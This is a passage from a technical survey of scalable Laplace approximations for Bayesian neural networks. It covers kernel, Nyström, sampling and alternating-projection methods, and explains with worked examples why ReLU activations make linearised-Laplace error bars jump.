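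The benchmark's other results were mixed. With noise added to medical images, Laplace-LoRA became less confident in its wrong answers, while the plain model stayed confident. Temperature scaling was again competitive. When a model had to choose its own training examples in batches of ten, most Bayesian methods had a better likelihood than plain fine-tuning, but Laplace did not. The researchers suspect that so few examples gave a poor estimate of the curvature. On larger versions of WinoGrande, all the methods performed similarly. The researchers conclude that Laplace-LoRA is inconsistent across datasets and consider three other methods more promising.

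Laplace-LoRA nevertheless remains a standard baseline, for instance in *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026). Some researchers treat even fewer weights as uncertain. *Toward Ethical AI Through Bayesian Uncertainty in Neural Question Answering* (2025) fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, with LoRA but applied a diagonal Laplace approximation only to the small classifier on top. Laplace slightly improved accuracy when the model could decline to answer questions on which it had low confidence, and it had a modest effect on calibration. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses no adapters and computes Kronecker factors at a fixed model checkpoint.

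## Keeping all correlations without building the matrix

There are also ways to avoid the P×P matrix without discarding correlations. When a network has more parameters than training examples, one can compute exactly the same error bars from a smaller matrix whose size depends on the number of examples. When both matrices are too large, several methods approximate the error bars while still allowing any two parameters to be correlated.

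### The same variance from an N×N matrix

Take a network with one output and stack the N training Jacobians into a matrix J with N rows and P columns. With the Λₙ on the diagonal of a matrix Λ, the Gauss–Newton matrix is JᵀΛJ. Let K = JJᵀ be the N×N matrix of inner products between Jacobians. The matrix inversion identity, also called the Woodbury identity, then gives

(JᵀΛJ + αI)⁻¹ = (1/α) [I − Jᵀ(K + αΛ⁻¹)⁻¹J]

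We can check this by multiplying the square bracket by JᵀΛJ + αI. The term with the inverse becomes JᵀΛ(K + αΛ⁻¹)(K + αΛ⁻¹)⁻¹J, which simplifies to JᵀΛJ. It cancels the other JᵀΛJ and leaves αI, as it should.

Now write k(x, x′) = J(x)J(x′)ᵀ for the inner product of two Jacobians, and k_x for the column of inner products between x and the N training inputs. Multiplying the identity by J(x) on the left and J(x)ᵀ on the right gives the kernel form of the predictive variance:

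variance at x = (1/α) [k(x, x) − k_xᵀ(K + αΛ⁻¹)⁻¹k_x]

The only matrix to factorise is now N×N. The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the reduction due to the data. In the two-parameter network, only the example at x = 1 has a nonzero Jacobian, so computing the variance at x = 2 takes three inner products: k(2, 2) = 9.686, k(2, 1) = 3.687 and k(1, 1) = 1.516. The prior variance is 9.686/0.2 = 48.4, and subtracting the reduction of 39.6 leaves 8.8, which matches the earlier result.

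With C outputs, J has NC rows and K is NC×NC. In softmax classification, adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so Λ has no inverse. We therefore replace (K + αΛ⁻¹)⁻¹ with Λ^½(Λ^½KΛ^½ + αI)⁻¹Λ^½, which is the same matrix when Λ is invertible.

### Linearised Laplace as a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. It is completely specified by a mean function and a kernel, which gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. If θ is drawn from the prior, the linearised network is a random function drawn from a Gaussian process with kernel k(x, x′)/α. Immer and colleagues show that conditioning this process on the training data is equivalent to inference over the linearised network's parameters. For regression, the kernel form above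 is the textbook formula for a Gaussian process with noise variance σ².

The inner product of Jacobians is the neural tangent kernel, evaluated here at the trained weights. It is large and positive when the same small parameter changes would move the outputs at x and x′ in the same direction. A training example whose Jacobian is perpendicular to J(x) therefore does not directly reduce the uncertainty at x, however close the two inputs are.

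With two classes, Λ⁻¹ replaces the noise variance, so an example the network classifies confidently counts as a very noisy measurement.

### When each form is cheaper

Building K takes about (NC)²P operations, and factorising it takes about (NC)³/3. For the 3,301-parameter network with 500 examples, the total is 9 × 10⁸ operations, about a twentieth of what the P×P matrix requires. An error bar at a new input takes about 3.6 million operations instead of 11 million. But the program must keep all 500 training Jacobians in memory or recompute them for each prediction.

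For small networks with large datasets, the P×P matrix is smaller than the NC×NC matrix. For a LeNet with 46,024 parameters, trained on 60,000 images of digits in ten classes, the P×P matrix takes 8.5 GB and the NC×NC matrix takes 1.4 TB. The kernel form generally needs less memory when NC is smaller than P.

Neither form is feasible for the 11-million-parameter classifier with 50,000 images in 100 classes. Its kernel matrix would take 100 TB and its Gauss–Newton matrix 484 TB. The methods below avoid building either matrix. In the table, "free" directions are those that no training example constrains.

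| Method | What is exact | What is approximate | Largest network reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset of examples | all parameter correlations, for the chosen examples | ignores the other examples and treats outputs as independent | convolutional image classifier |
| Nyström | curvature within about 20 directions | gives every other direction zero variance | vision transformer, about 86 million parameters |
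| Sampling by least squares | the distribution of the samples, if the solver converges | stops the solver early and uses a finite number of samples | ResNet-50, 25 million parameters |
| Refitting | the variance for an infinitesimal change to the loss | uses a finite change, and usually one refit for many inputs | 50 tanh units |
| Alternating projections | the prior variance in free directions, after enough rounds | gives every constrained direction zero variance | vision transformer, 28 million parameters |
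| Low rank plus prior | variance along the leading eigenvectors | treats all other directions as free | image classifier, 4 million parameters |
| Active subspaces | variance along the leading eigenvectors | gives other directions zero variance and reweights the data | recurrent network, 1.6 million parameters |

### Using only some of the examples

The simplest remedy is to build the kernel matrix from M randomly chosen training examples. Immer and colleagues give the computational complexity as order M³ + M²P, plus MP + M² for each prediction. This version also treats the C outputs as independent, according to *Accelerated Linearized Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Deng, Zhou and Zhu, 2022). With M = 3,200 and ten classes, it therefore needs ten matrices of 41 MB each instead of one of 4.1 GB.

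For a fixed α, leaving out examples can only widen the error bars, because each example adds curvature. Even so, Immer and colleagues found that 50 examples were enough to beat the plain network, and that performance kept improving as M grew. On CIFAR-10, a subset of 3,200 examples gave a negative log-likelihood of 0.555 and a calibration error of 0.017. Linearised Laplace with Kronecker factors, which used all the training data, scored 0.601 and 0.084. The Kronecker version was slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images, scoring 0.843 against 0.820.

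On Fashion-MNIST the subset again had lower calibration error, but the Kronecker version had better likelihood and higher accuracy (92.3% against 91.4%). Immer and colleagues attribute the subset's better calibration to keeping all the parameter correlations. They suspect that summarising the data better than a random subset does would improve likelihood and accuracy.

### A Nyström approximation

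Deng and colleagues instead look for a few directions in parameter space that explain most of the kernel. Their method, ELLA, applies the Nyström approximation, which estimates the leading eigenvectors of a large kernel matrix from a random sample of its rows and columns. It has four steps:

1. Draw M random pairs of a training example and one of its outputs, and compute the gradient of that output for each pair.
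2. Form the M×M matrix of inner products between these gradients and find its d largest eigenvalues λⱼ, with eigenvectors uⱼ.
3. Combine the gradients into d directions in parameter space, vⱼ = J̃ᵀuⱼ/√λⱼ, where J̃ is the matrix of sampled gradients. These directions have unit length and are perpendicular to one another.
4. Replace the Jacobian of every input by the d numbers J(x)vⱼ for each output, and run linearised Laplace with these short vectors.

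The last step inverts only a d×d matrix. Deng and colleagues use M = 2,000 and d = 20. Forward-mode automatic differentiation computes each J(x)vⱼ along with the network's output in a single forward pass, so a prediction takes 20 passes. The program stores 20 vectors, each the size of the network, and recomputes the 2,000 gradients when it needs them.

This amounts to letting the parameters vary only within 20 directions, so for a fixed α the method can underestimate the variance of full linearised Laplace but not overestimate it. In the two-parameter network, the variance at x = 2 is 8.8, of which 5.2 comes from the direction the data constrain and 3.6 from the free direction. A one-direction Nyström approximation finds only the constrained direction, so it gives a variance of 5.2.

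Deng and colleagues prove that the error in the covariance is at most the sum of a constant, 1/α, and a term that shrinks as M grows. In a network with free directions, no choice of M removes the constant, because the true variance in those directions is 1/α and the approximation sets it to zero. The error matters little for inputs whose Jacobians resemble those of the training data, but it can be large for unusual inputs.

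On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20, ELLA lowered the negative log-likelihood from 0.282 to 0.233 and the calibration error from 0.039 to 0.009. Last-layer Laplace reached 0.269 and 0.034. The Kronecker and diagonal versions on all weights had negative log-likelihoods of 0.852 and 0.728, much worse than the plain network. Deng and colleagues could not explain this failure, so we can learn little from the experiment about how ELLA compares with a working Kronecker version. The gains were smaller for ViT-B, a vision transformer, on the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset, where the negative log-likelihood fell from 0.700 to 0.695 and the calibration error from 0.039 to 0.022.

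These results also depend on how much of the training data the method uses. As Deng and colleagues added examples to the d×d matrix, the test likelihood first improved and then got worse, because the error bars became too narrow. They saw the same pattern with last-layer Laplace, and tuning α only partly fixed it. They therefore stop adding examples when the likelihood on validation data starts to fall. The result no longer approximates linearised Laplace on the full training set, and the number of examples becomes a second constant to tune, alongside α.

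### Sampling by solving least-squares problems

A factorised matrix makes it easy to draw parameters from the Gaussian, but one can also obtain such draws by solving an optimisation problem with random targets. Antorán and colleagues build on this idea, known as sample-then-optimise. One draws a random parameter vector z₀ from the prior and random noise εₙ with covariance Λₙ⁻¹ for each example, and then minimises

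½ Σₙ (J(xₙ)z − εₙ)ᵀ Λₙ (J(xₙ)z − εₙ) + (α/2)‖z − z₀‖²

This is ordinary regularised least squares, and the solution is

z = (G + αI)⁻¹(αz₀ + JᵀΛε)

The vector αz₀ has covariance αI, and JᵀΛε has covariance G, so their sum has covariance G + αI. Multiplying this covariance by its inverse on both sides gives the covariance of z, (G + αI)⁻¹, which is exactly that of the Laplace approximation. Stochastic gradient descent can find z without building any large matrix. Each sample z changes the output by J(x)z, which takes about as much computation to evaluate as running the network. The spread of these changes over many samples gives the error bar.

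Fitting pure noise with mini-batches is slow because the gradients vary a lot between batches. Antorán and colleagues move the noise into the penalty term by replacing εₙ with zero and z₀ with z₀ + JᵀΛε/α. The solution stays the same, but the program can compute the gradient of the noisy part exactly. On a LeNet with 29,226 parameters, this version produced more accurate samples than the standard one, even with batches a sixteenth of the size.

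MacKay's update for α requires the effective dimension γ, which the same samples can estimate by averaging zᵀGz, without a determinant or an inverse. On the LeNet, the sampled procedure converged to the same α as the exact one in about three updates. With Kronecker factors the procedure converged to a different value, and with a diagonal approximation it diverged.

Antorán and colleagues compared predictions from 64 samples with those of exact linearised Laplace on three LeNets, the largest with 46,024 parameters. On all three, the sampled predictions were closer to the exact ones than those from diagonal or Kronecker-factored approximations, and the difference was greater for larger networks. Even with a perfect solver, random sampling error typically puts a standard deviation estimated from 64 samples off by about 9%.

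For the 11-million-parameter ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the effective dimension was about 700, so the data determined only a tiny fraction of the possible directions. Updating α with two samples took 45 minutes on one A100 GPU, compared with 20 minutes using Kronecker factors. The table gives test log-likelihoods, where higher is better. The last column scores the labels of several images jointly, drawing 40 images with repeats from sets of five, so a good score depends on the correlations between predictions.

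| Method | Single images | Joint predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | −1.40 | −55.9 |
| Ensemble of five | −0.90 | −31.1 |
| Kronecker factors | −1.12 | −29.4 |
| Sampling | −1.07 | −26.8 |

The ensemble is clearly best on single images, and sampling is best on joint predictions for sets of five images. For sets of two, Kronecker factors are slightly better than sampling.

On ImageNet, with a 25-million-parameter ResNet-50, each update of α took about 26 hours, and α was still falling after six updates. Sampling improved the single-image log-likelihood only from −0.936 to −0.924, while an ensemble of five networks reached −0.815. Guessing from the trend in α, Antorán and colleagues also tried a value ten times smaller, which gave −0.917 and the best joint predictions. They had enough compute for only one run, so it is unclear how much these figures would vary between runs.

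The kernel form also has a sampling version, called Matheron's rule. Antorán and colleagues used it for a network with 3 million parameters that reconstructs an X-ray scan of a walnut from 7,680 measurements. The system of equations has one unknown per measurement, and conjugate gradients solve it without factorising a matrix. Choosing α took about a hundredth of the time taken by an earlier method that computed determinants. Doubling the number of measurements increased the computation by only a quarter, whereas the earlier method could not handle the larger problem.

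### Reading the variance from a second fit

If the data determine an output only loosely, a slight pull on that output during training will move it a long way. McInerney and Kallus (2024), in *Hessian-Free Laplace in Bayesian Deep Learning*, turn this into a way of measuring the variance. They add λf(x, θ) to the log posterior, where λ is a small number, train again from θ*, and calculate

variance at x ≈ (new output at x − old output at x) / λ

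To see why this works, let A be the curvature of the loss at θ*. The extra term has gradient λJ(x)ᵀ, and the loss has an opposing gradient of A times the change in the parameters. The two balance when the parameters have moved by λA⁻¹J(x)ᵀ. This changes the output by λJ(x)A⁻¹J(x)ᵀ, which is λ times the variance.

In the two-parameter network at x = 1, refitting with λ = 0.1 raises the output by 0.108, so the estimated variance is 1.08. The Gauss–Newton value is 0.88. Most of the difference arises because refitting the original network reflects the full Hessian, which gives an exact variance of 1.09. Refitting the linearised network would give 0.88.

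The basic method needs a new fit for every input, so McInerney and Kallus also propose a single refit that shifts the average output over a set of evaluation inputs. They prove that this average is the best single choice in a least-squares sense. However, the output at x now moves in proportion to its average covariance with the outputs at all the evaluation inputs, rather than to its own variance. This covariance can differ considerably from the variance and can even be negative, so the algorithm takes the absolute value.

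They tested the single-refit version on four toy regression problems, using networks with 50 tanh units. In the gap of a sine-wave problem, its 95% intervals contained 92.5% of the held-out targets, compared with 92.5% for the full Hessian and 88.8% for the Gauss–Newton matrix. But it gave those targets a lower likelihood than the full Hessian did, and near the data its likelihood was lower than with either matrix. No test on a larger network supports the method so far.

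### Alternating projections

Miani and colleagues use a Gaussian with variance 1/α in every direction that leaves the linearised training predictions unchanged, and zero variance in all others. In the two-parameter network, this gives a variance of 0 at the training input x = 1 and 3.6 at x = 2. The Gaussian keeps exactly the part that a one-direction Nyström approximation discards.

This choice follows from their view that a network should have no uncertainty about noise-free training targets. It also approximates linearised Laplace, and they prove that the two covariance matrices differ by at most 1/(τ + α), where τ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of G. The difference is small if the data constrain every non-free direction strongly. They leave open how well the method applies to noisy data.

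Drawing a sample means taking a random vector and removing every component that would change a training prediction. Doing this in one step would require inverting the NC×NC kernel matrix. Von Neumann's method of alternating projections does it one batch of examples at a time:

1. Split the training data into batches of S examples. For each batch b, let J_b be its stacked Jacobians, and compute and store the inverse of the small matrix J_bJ_bᵀ, which has SC rows.
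2. Draw a vector v of P independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/α.
3. Replace v by v − J_bᵀ(J_bJ_bᵀ)⁻¹J_bv. The new v no longer changes the predictions for batch b.
4. Do the same for the next batch, and so on through the training set. Later batches partly undo the work of earlier ones, so repeat the whole pass t times.
5. Add v to θ*.

Automatic differentiation computes products with J_b and its transpose, so the program never stores the Jacobians. When P is much larger than NC, each sample takes on the order of t·P·N operations, about the same as t epochs of training, and memory use grows in proportion to P.

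The number of passes needed depends on how similar the batches are. With two batches, each further pass multiplies the worst-case error by about cos²φ, where φ is the smallest angle between the directions the two batches constrain. Reducing the error a thousandfold takes five passes at 60 degrees and about 226 at 10 degrees. Poor conditioning can therefore slow this method as well, even though the final projection has only the eigenvalues 0 and 1.

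The value of α comes almost for free. Maximising the marginal likelihood gives α = k/‖θ*‖², where k is the rank of G, and random vectors can estimate k. (Miani and colleagues print the reciprocal, which is the prior variance.)

The method matched the plain network's accuracy and likelihood to three decimal places on the four standard image datasets tested. It detected unfamiliar images at least as well as the plain network's confidence did in all ten comparisons. The largest gain was for a network trained on clothing images, whose score for recognising Japanese characters as unfamiliar rose from 0.664 to 0.867.

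ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and for about a million images the stored inverses would take up at least 4 TB. Miani and colleagues therefore used a variant that needs one gradient per example instead of 1,000 for their ImageNet experiment, on a Swin vision transformer with 28 million parameters. The variant keeps only each example's loss unchanged, to first order. This is a weaker requirement, since probability can move from one wrong class to another without affecting the loss.

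| Measure | Plain network | Loss-preserving variant |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 71.6% |
| Negative log-likelihood | 1.358 | 1.427 |
| Calibration error | 0.136 | 0.107 |
| Average confidence | 62.6% | 61.8% |
| Detection of unfamiliar images | 0.751 | 0.756 |

The run shows that the algorithm scales, but it only partly improved the predictions. Calibration error fell, but accuracy and likelihood became slightly worse, and the confidence of both versions remained about ten percentage points below their accuracy. The variant did much more harm on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell from 89.4% to 85.5% and the negative log-likelihood rose from 0.422 to 2.643. Only the full method guarantees unchanged training predictions, and Miani and colleagues did not run it on ImageNet.

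### Low-rank curvature

The remaining methods look for the leading eigenvectors of G itself. The Lanczos algorithm finds them from products of G with vectors, so the program never builds G, though it has to guard against the rounding errors described earlier. Weber and colleagues designed their laplax library around such products. Its low-rank option keeps the d largest eigenvalues λⱼ with eigenvectors uⱼ and uses the prior everywhere else, which gives

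variance at x = (1/α) [‖J(x)‖² − Σⱼ (λⱼ/(λⱼ + α)) (J(x)uⱼ)²]

Leaving out an eigenvector omits a reduction in variance, so for a fixed α this formula can only overestimate the variance, whereas Nyström can only underestimate it. In the two-parameter network, G has rank one, so a single eigenvector recovers the exact 8.8.

On Weber and colleagues' noisy sine wave, the low-rank version performed much like the full matrix under three of the four tuning methods. With gradient descent on the predictive likelihood, for example, the negative log-likelihood was 0.50 for the low-rank version and 0.51 for the full matrix. The exception was gradient descent on the marginal likelihood, where the low-rank version predicted better, with 0.51 against 0.90 for the full matrix.

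Storing d eigenvectors takes d times as much memory as the network. *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* reduces the memory needed by compressing each vector with a random projection as soon as the Lanczos algorithm produces it. In the celebrity-face tests of Miani and colleagues, the compressed method detected the three missing classes as well as uncompressed low-rank Laplace did. Alternating projections scored 0.01 to 0.02 higher with the same memory limit.

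*Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* also uses Lanczos but allows no variance outside the d leading eigenvectors, which it calls the active subspace. It also divides the data term by N, so the posterior uses the average loss instead of the summed loss and the error bars no longer shrink as data accumulate. The paper presents this as a different posterior rather than an approximation to the usual one.

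The paper increases d until the 90% intervals contain 90% of held-out targets. On a toy regression problem with 50 examples, the averaged loss needed 2 directions and the summed loss needed 31. With 1,000 examples, they needed 2 and 43. On 1,030 measurements of concrete strength, with a network of about a million weights, the averaged loss needed 3 directions. With the summed loss, the intervals contained only about 60% of the targets even when 50 directions were used.

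The paper attributes the poor coverage to the summed loss, which narrows the posterior as N grows. Coverage also suffers because the method discards the directions in which the full Laplace posterior is widest, and because the intervals, as the paper describes them, leave out the observation noise. Without that noise, they would not cover noisy targets even if the parameters were known exactly. Averaging the loss widens the intervals enough to compensate, but this does not show that the usual posterior is too narrow.

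The largest test used a recurrent network with 1.6 million weights, which generates molecules as strings of characters. Of 10,000 strings from the unperturbed network, 8,692 described valid molecules. Drawing weights from the summed-loss posterior left this number almost unchanged. Drawing them from the averaged-loss posterior reduced it to 6,863 with one direction and 4,435 with three.

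## How ReLU makes the error bars jump

Most of the methods that need less computation change how the covariance is computed but keep the full Jacobian J(x), which causes problems with ReLU units. Foong and colleagues ran linearised Laplace on their two clusters of sine-wave data with 50 ReLU units in place of the tanh units. The predicted mean was continuous, but the error band had sudden steps, which they called "strange discontinuous behaviour". They attributed the steps to the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters, which are discontinuous because ReLU has a kink, so they used tanh elsewhere. They give only one plot and a brief explanation, but a network with one hidden unit is enough to work out the details.

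### Which derivatives switch on

Take a single input x and the network

f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + b₂

The unit switches on where w₁x + b₁ = 0, so its kink is at x = −b₁/w₁. The Jacobian has four entries:

| Parameter | Derivative with the unit off | Derivative with the unit on | At the kink |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0 | w₂x | jumps |
| b₁ | 0 | w₂ | jumps |
| w₂ | 0 | w₁x + b₁ | continuous |
| b₂ | 1 | 1 | continuous |

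The derivative with respect to w₂ is the unit's output, which grows gradually from zero. The derivatives with respect to w₁ and b₁ contain the slope of ReLU, which jumps from 0 to 1.

The predictive variance is J(x)ΣJ(x)ᵀ, and Σ is the same matrix for every input. A jump in J(x) therefore normally makes the variance jump too. If J₋ is the Jacobian just before the unit switches on and d = (w₂x, w₂, 0, 0) is the sudden change, the variance changes by

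dΣdᵀ + 2dΣJ₋ᵀ

The first term is never negative, but the second can have either sign, so in a network with many units, switching one on can raise or lower the variance.

### A worked example

Let w₁ = 1, b₁ = −1, w₂ = 2 and b₂ = 0, so that the output is zero up to the kink at x = 1 and then rises with slope 2. Let α = 1, let the noise variance be 0.1, and let the training inputs be 0 and 2. With the parameters in the order of the table, the training Jacobians are

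J(0) = (0, 0, 0, 1)

J(2) = (4, 2, 1, 1)

In the kernel form, the matrix to invert contains their inner products, with 0.1 added to the diagonal:

K + 0.1·I = (1.1, 1; 1, 22.1)

Just to the left of x = 1, the Jacobian is (0, 0, 0, 1). Its inner product with itself, which is the prior variance, is 1, and its inner products with the two training Jacobians are also 1. The data reduce the variance by 0.91, to 0.09. Just to the right of x = 1, the Jacobian is (2, 2, 0, 1). The prior variance is now 9, and the inner products with the training Jacobians are 1 and 13. The data reduce the variance by 7.81, to 1.19.

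The standard deviation thus rises from 0.30 to 1.09 at a point where the mean is zero on both sides. The variance falls again further right, to 0.35 at x = 1.5 and 0.10 at the training input x = 2. To the left of the kink, the variance is 0.09 everywhere, even between x = 0 and x = 1, where there are no data.

These weights make the arithmetic easy, but they are not an exact mode. No pair of targets would make them a mode, because the example at x = 2 pulls w₁ and b₁ in the same direction, while weight decay pulls them in opposite directions, since w₁ = 1 and b₁ = −1. The jump also occurs at an exact mode. If the training inputs are −2 and 1 and their targets are −0.07 and 2.90, the loss has an exact local minimum at w₁ = b₁ = 1, w₂ = √2 and b₂ = 0. The kink is then at x = −1, where the variance jumps from 0.09 to 4.09.

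Last-layer Laplace avoids the problem because it treats only w₂ and b₂ as uncertain, and the output's derivatives with respect to them are continuous. In the first example, it gives a variance of 0.08 on both sides of the kink. The error bars from the diagonal and Kronecker versions over all the weights still jump, since these versions use the same Jacobian.

In a classifier, the jump also changes the predicted probabilities. If the variance of a logit of 2 rises from 0.09 to 1.19, the probit approximation lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.84. Two almost identical inputs on either side of a kink would get these two probabilities, even though the trained network gives them almost the same logit.

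### A kink that cannot move

The jump stands in for something real. In the original network, a change in b₁ moves the kink. Raising b₁ from −1 to −0.7 moves it from x = 1 to x = 0.7, and the output starts to rise earlier. The linearised network computes its derivatives at θ*, where the kink is at 1, so it can only add a fixed amount wherever the unit was already on:

| Input x | Trained network | Original network with b₁ = −0.7 | Linearised network with b₁ = −0.7 |
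|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| just below 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| just above 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The two versions agree except between the old and new positions of the kink, where the original network has a ramp and the linearised network has a step. So each function drawn from the linearised network is discontinuous at x = 1, as the error band is, although the average of these functions is continuous.

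Suppose b₁ is the only uncertain parameter, with standard deviation s. At x = 1 the original network outputs 2·max(0, δ), where δ is the random change in b₁. The variance of this output is 34% of 4s². The linearised network gives a variance of 0 just to the left of x = 1, which is too small, and 4s² just to the right, which is too large.

The linearised network misses uncertainty well beyond the kink. Under the Gaussian of the worked example, about 24% of parameter draws would switch the unit on at x = 0.5, but it stays off there in every draw of the linearised network. When Foong and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample the parameters of a network with two ReLU units, the kinks moved from sample to sample, which widened the uncertainty in the gap. Running the original network with draws from the Laplace Gaussian would also let the kinks move, but the fits would be poor, as described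 earlier.

### Many units

A network with one hidden layer and one input can have a jump for every hidden unit. With several inputs, each unit's kink is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional boundary, and the variance jumps when the input crosses it. The error bars can look like a few large steps or a rough curve, depending on how many units there are and where their kinks lie.

Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, analysed the limit of infinitely many units with random weights. In this limit each unit contributes a vanishing share of the Jacobian, so the individual jumps disappear, but some roughness remains. If a small move in the input switches a fraction p of the units, the squared length of the change in the Jacobian is proportional to p, so its length is proportional to √p. For inputs of length one, the first-layer part of the Jacobian can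 therefore change by as much as the square root of the distance moved, so a move of 0.0001 can change it by as much as 0.01. When only the second layer is trainable, the change is at most proportional to the distance.

Bietti and Mairal note that networks of finite width need not have even this limited smoothness. Training can also bring kinks together. *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020) tracked the kinks of networks with one hidden layer during training and found that they hardly moved when the initial weights had a large scale, but gathered in tight clusters, often at training inputs, when the scale was small. The jumps from the kinks in a cluster would then occur almost at the same place.

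*Beyond ReLU* (Holzmüller and Schölpple, 2025) proved that the smoothness of the limiting kernel depends on which derivative of the activation function is the first to be discontinuous, and not on the number of layers, except in some special cases such as networks without biases.

Linearised Laplace can still be useful with ReLU units. In *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization*, Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues (2023) used it to minimise functions that take a lot of time or resources to evaluate. The search chooses each new input using a model's predicted mean and error bar. With a three-layer ReLU network, the method matched or beat a standard Gaussian process on two test functions with two inputs and on a search for an image of 784 pixels. Kristiadi and colleagues attribute this to the network's accurate mean predictions, so the result is weak evidence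 about the error bars. The search also followed the gradient of the error bar with respect to the input, and that gradient does not show a jump because it describes only the slope on one side.

### Units that are off on all the data

The weights of a unit that is off for every training example keep their prior variance of 1/α, which is why subnetwork Laplace can select them first. They are also uncorrelated with the rest of the network, so the variance always jumps upwards when a new input switches the unit on. For a unit with output weight v and its kink at x = k, the jump is

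(v²/α)(k² + 1)

If we add such a unit to the worked example, with input weight 1, bias −3 and output weight 0.5, neither training prediction changes. But at x = 3 the unit raises the variance from 1.36 to 3.86.

In the first hidden layer, such a jump cannot occur in a gap between groups of data. Each unit is on in a half-space (a half-line if there is only one input), and a half-space that contains no training points also contains no point between them. In deeper layers, a unit can be on in a region of almost any shape, so an unused unit can switch on in the middle of a gap.

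*Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024) suggests that training with large steps can create units that are off on all the data, by pushing their kinks outside the data's range. These units then get no gradient from the examples, so the examples cannot turn them back on.

Only weight decay changes the weights of an unused unit, so at an exact mode they are zero and the unit causes no jump. But with plain gradient descent, a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay coefficient of 10⁻⁴, the weights shrink by only about 1% in 10,000 steps. Networks that stop training early can therefore keep unused units with sizeable weights.

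### Kinks in the training loss

As in the two-parameter network, the loss of a ReLU network has kinks in parameter space wherever a change of weights switches a unit on or off for a training example. Katende (2025), in *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning*, worked this out for one unit, ReLU(wx + b), and one example with target y. While the unit is off, the gradient of the squared-error loss is zero. As soon as it switches on, the gradient has length

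|y| · √(x² + 1)

For x = 2 and y = 2, this is a jump from 0 to 4.5, however small the change in the weights. The loss is smooth within any region of weight space where no unit switches between active and inactive on any example, and a quadratic fitted at θ* can be trusted only within the region around θ*.

In the worked example, the Gaussian extends past two such boundaries. About 13% of its probability is on settings with b₁ above zero, where the unit is on at x = 0, and about 3% is on settings where the unit is off at x = 2. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024) explain in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* that the Gauss–Newton matrix leaves out the part of the Hessian that contains information about switching units. For ReLU, even the full Hessian does not help in practice, because the second derivative of ReLU is an infinitely narrow spike at zero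 and software sets this derivative to zero everywhere.

Training can also end exactly on a kink. *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* shows that, as a single unit's kink moves along the input axis, the squared-error loss consists of parabolas joined at the training inputs. Sometimes the parabola on each side of a training input has its minimum on the other side. Training then moves the kink to that input from either side, and it stays there. The loss has a crease there and rises almost linearly on both sides, so no parabola fits it.

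When a kink falls exactly on a training input, the Gauss–Newton matrix depends on the slope the software assigns to ReLU at zero. In the worked example, changing b₁ to −2 puts the kink at the training input x = 2. Most software takes the slope at zero to be 0, so this training point gives no information about w₁ or b₁, and the variance just to the right of the kink is 20.05. If the software took the slope to be 1, the variance there would be 0.10.

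### Smoother activation functions

An activation function with a continuous slope makes the Jacobian continuous, and the predictive variance with it. Holzmüller and Schölpple classify activation functions by the first derivative that jumps, which determines what happens to the error bars:

| Activation | First derivative that jumps | Predictive variance |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, SELU | slope | jumps |
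| ELU, in its standard form | second derivative | continuous, with a kink |
| tanh, softplus, GELU, SiLU | none | smooth |

Leaky ReLU makes the jump slightly smaller but does not remove it.

Softplus shows what smoothing does. With a sharpness β, it is

log(1 + e^(βa)) / β

and its slope is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−βa)). As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU. The slope rises from 10% to 90% of its final value while a changes by 4.4/β, so for a unit with input weight w₁ the jump becomes a ramp of width 4.4/(β|w₁|) along the x axis.

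The next table gives the predictive variance in the worked example, with the same weights throughout:

| Input x | ReLU | Softplus, β = 100 | Softplus, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 1.0 | 0.09 on the left, 1.19 on the right | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 1.1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

With β = 100 the ramp is 0.04 wide and would look much like a jump on a plot. With β = 10 it is 0.44 wide, and the highest variance is about half that with ReLU. The mean changes by at most 0.14.

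Too much smoothing can stop the error bar from widening in the gap between the two training inputs. With β = 1, the ramp is 4.4 wide, more than twice the width of the gap, and the variance at x = 1 is 0.07, slightly below the 0.09 and 0.10 at the training inputs. This happens because the example has only one very soft unit with fixed weights. A network with many units, trained with softplus from the start, can still bend between the data points.

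A smooth activation can still give a steep ramp, because the ramp's width depends on β|w₁| and a unit with a large input weight is still close to a step. Similarly, Katende proves that the limit on how quickly the loss gradient can change must grow without bound as smooth activations approach ReLU. Results that rely on a smooth loss therefore do not carry over to ReLU by making the approximation sharper.

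GELU and SiLU also smooth out the jump, but their slopes overshoot a little. GELU's slope dips to −0.13, rises to 1.13 and then settles at 1. *Dimension reduction for derivative-informed operator learning* (2025) shows that all derivatives of softplus, GELU and SiLU are bounded, so none of them has a hidden spike like ReLU's. *Variational Laplace for Bayesian neural networks* (2020), which describes a related method that needs second derivatives, rules out ReLU because of the spike and uses softplus.

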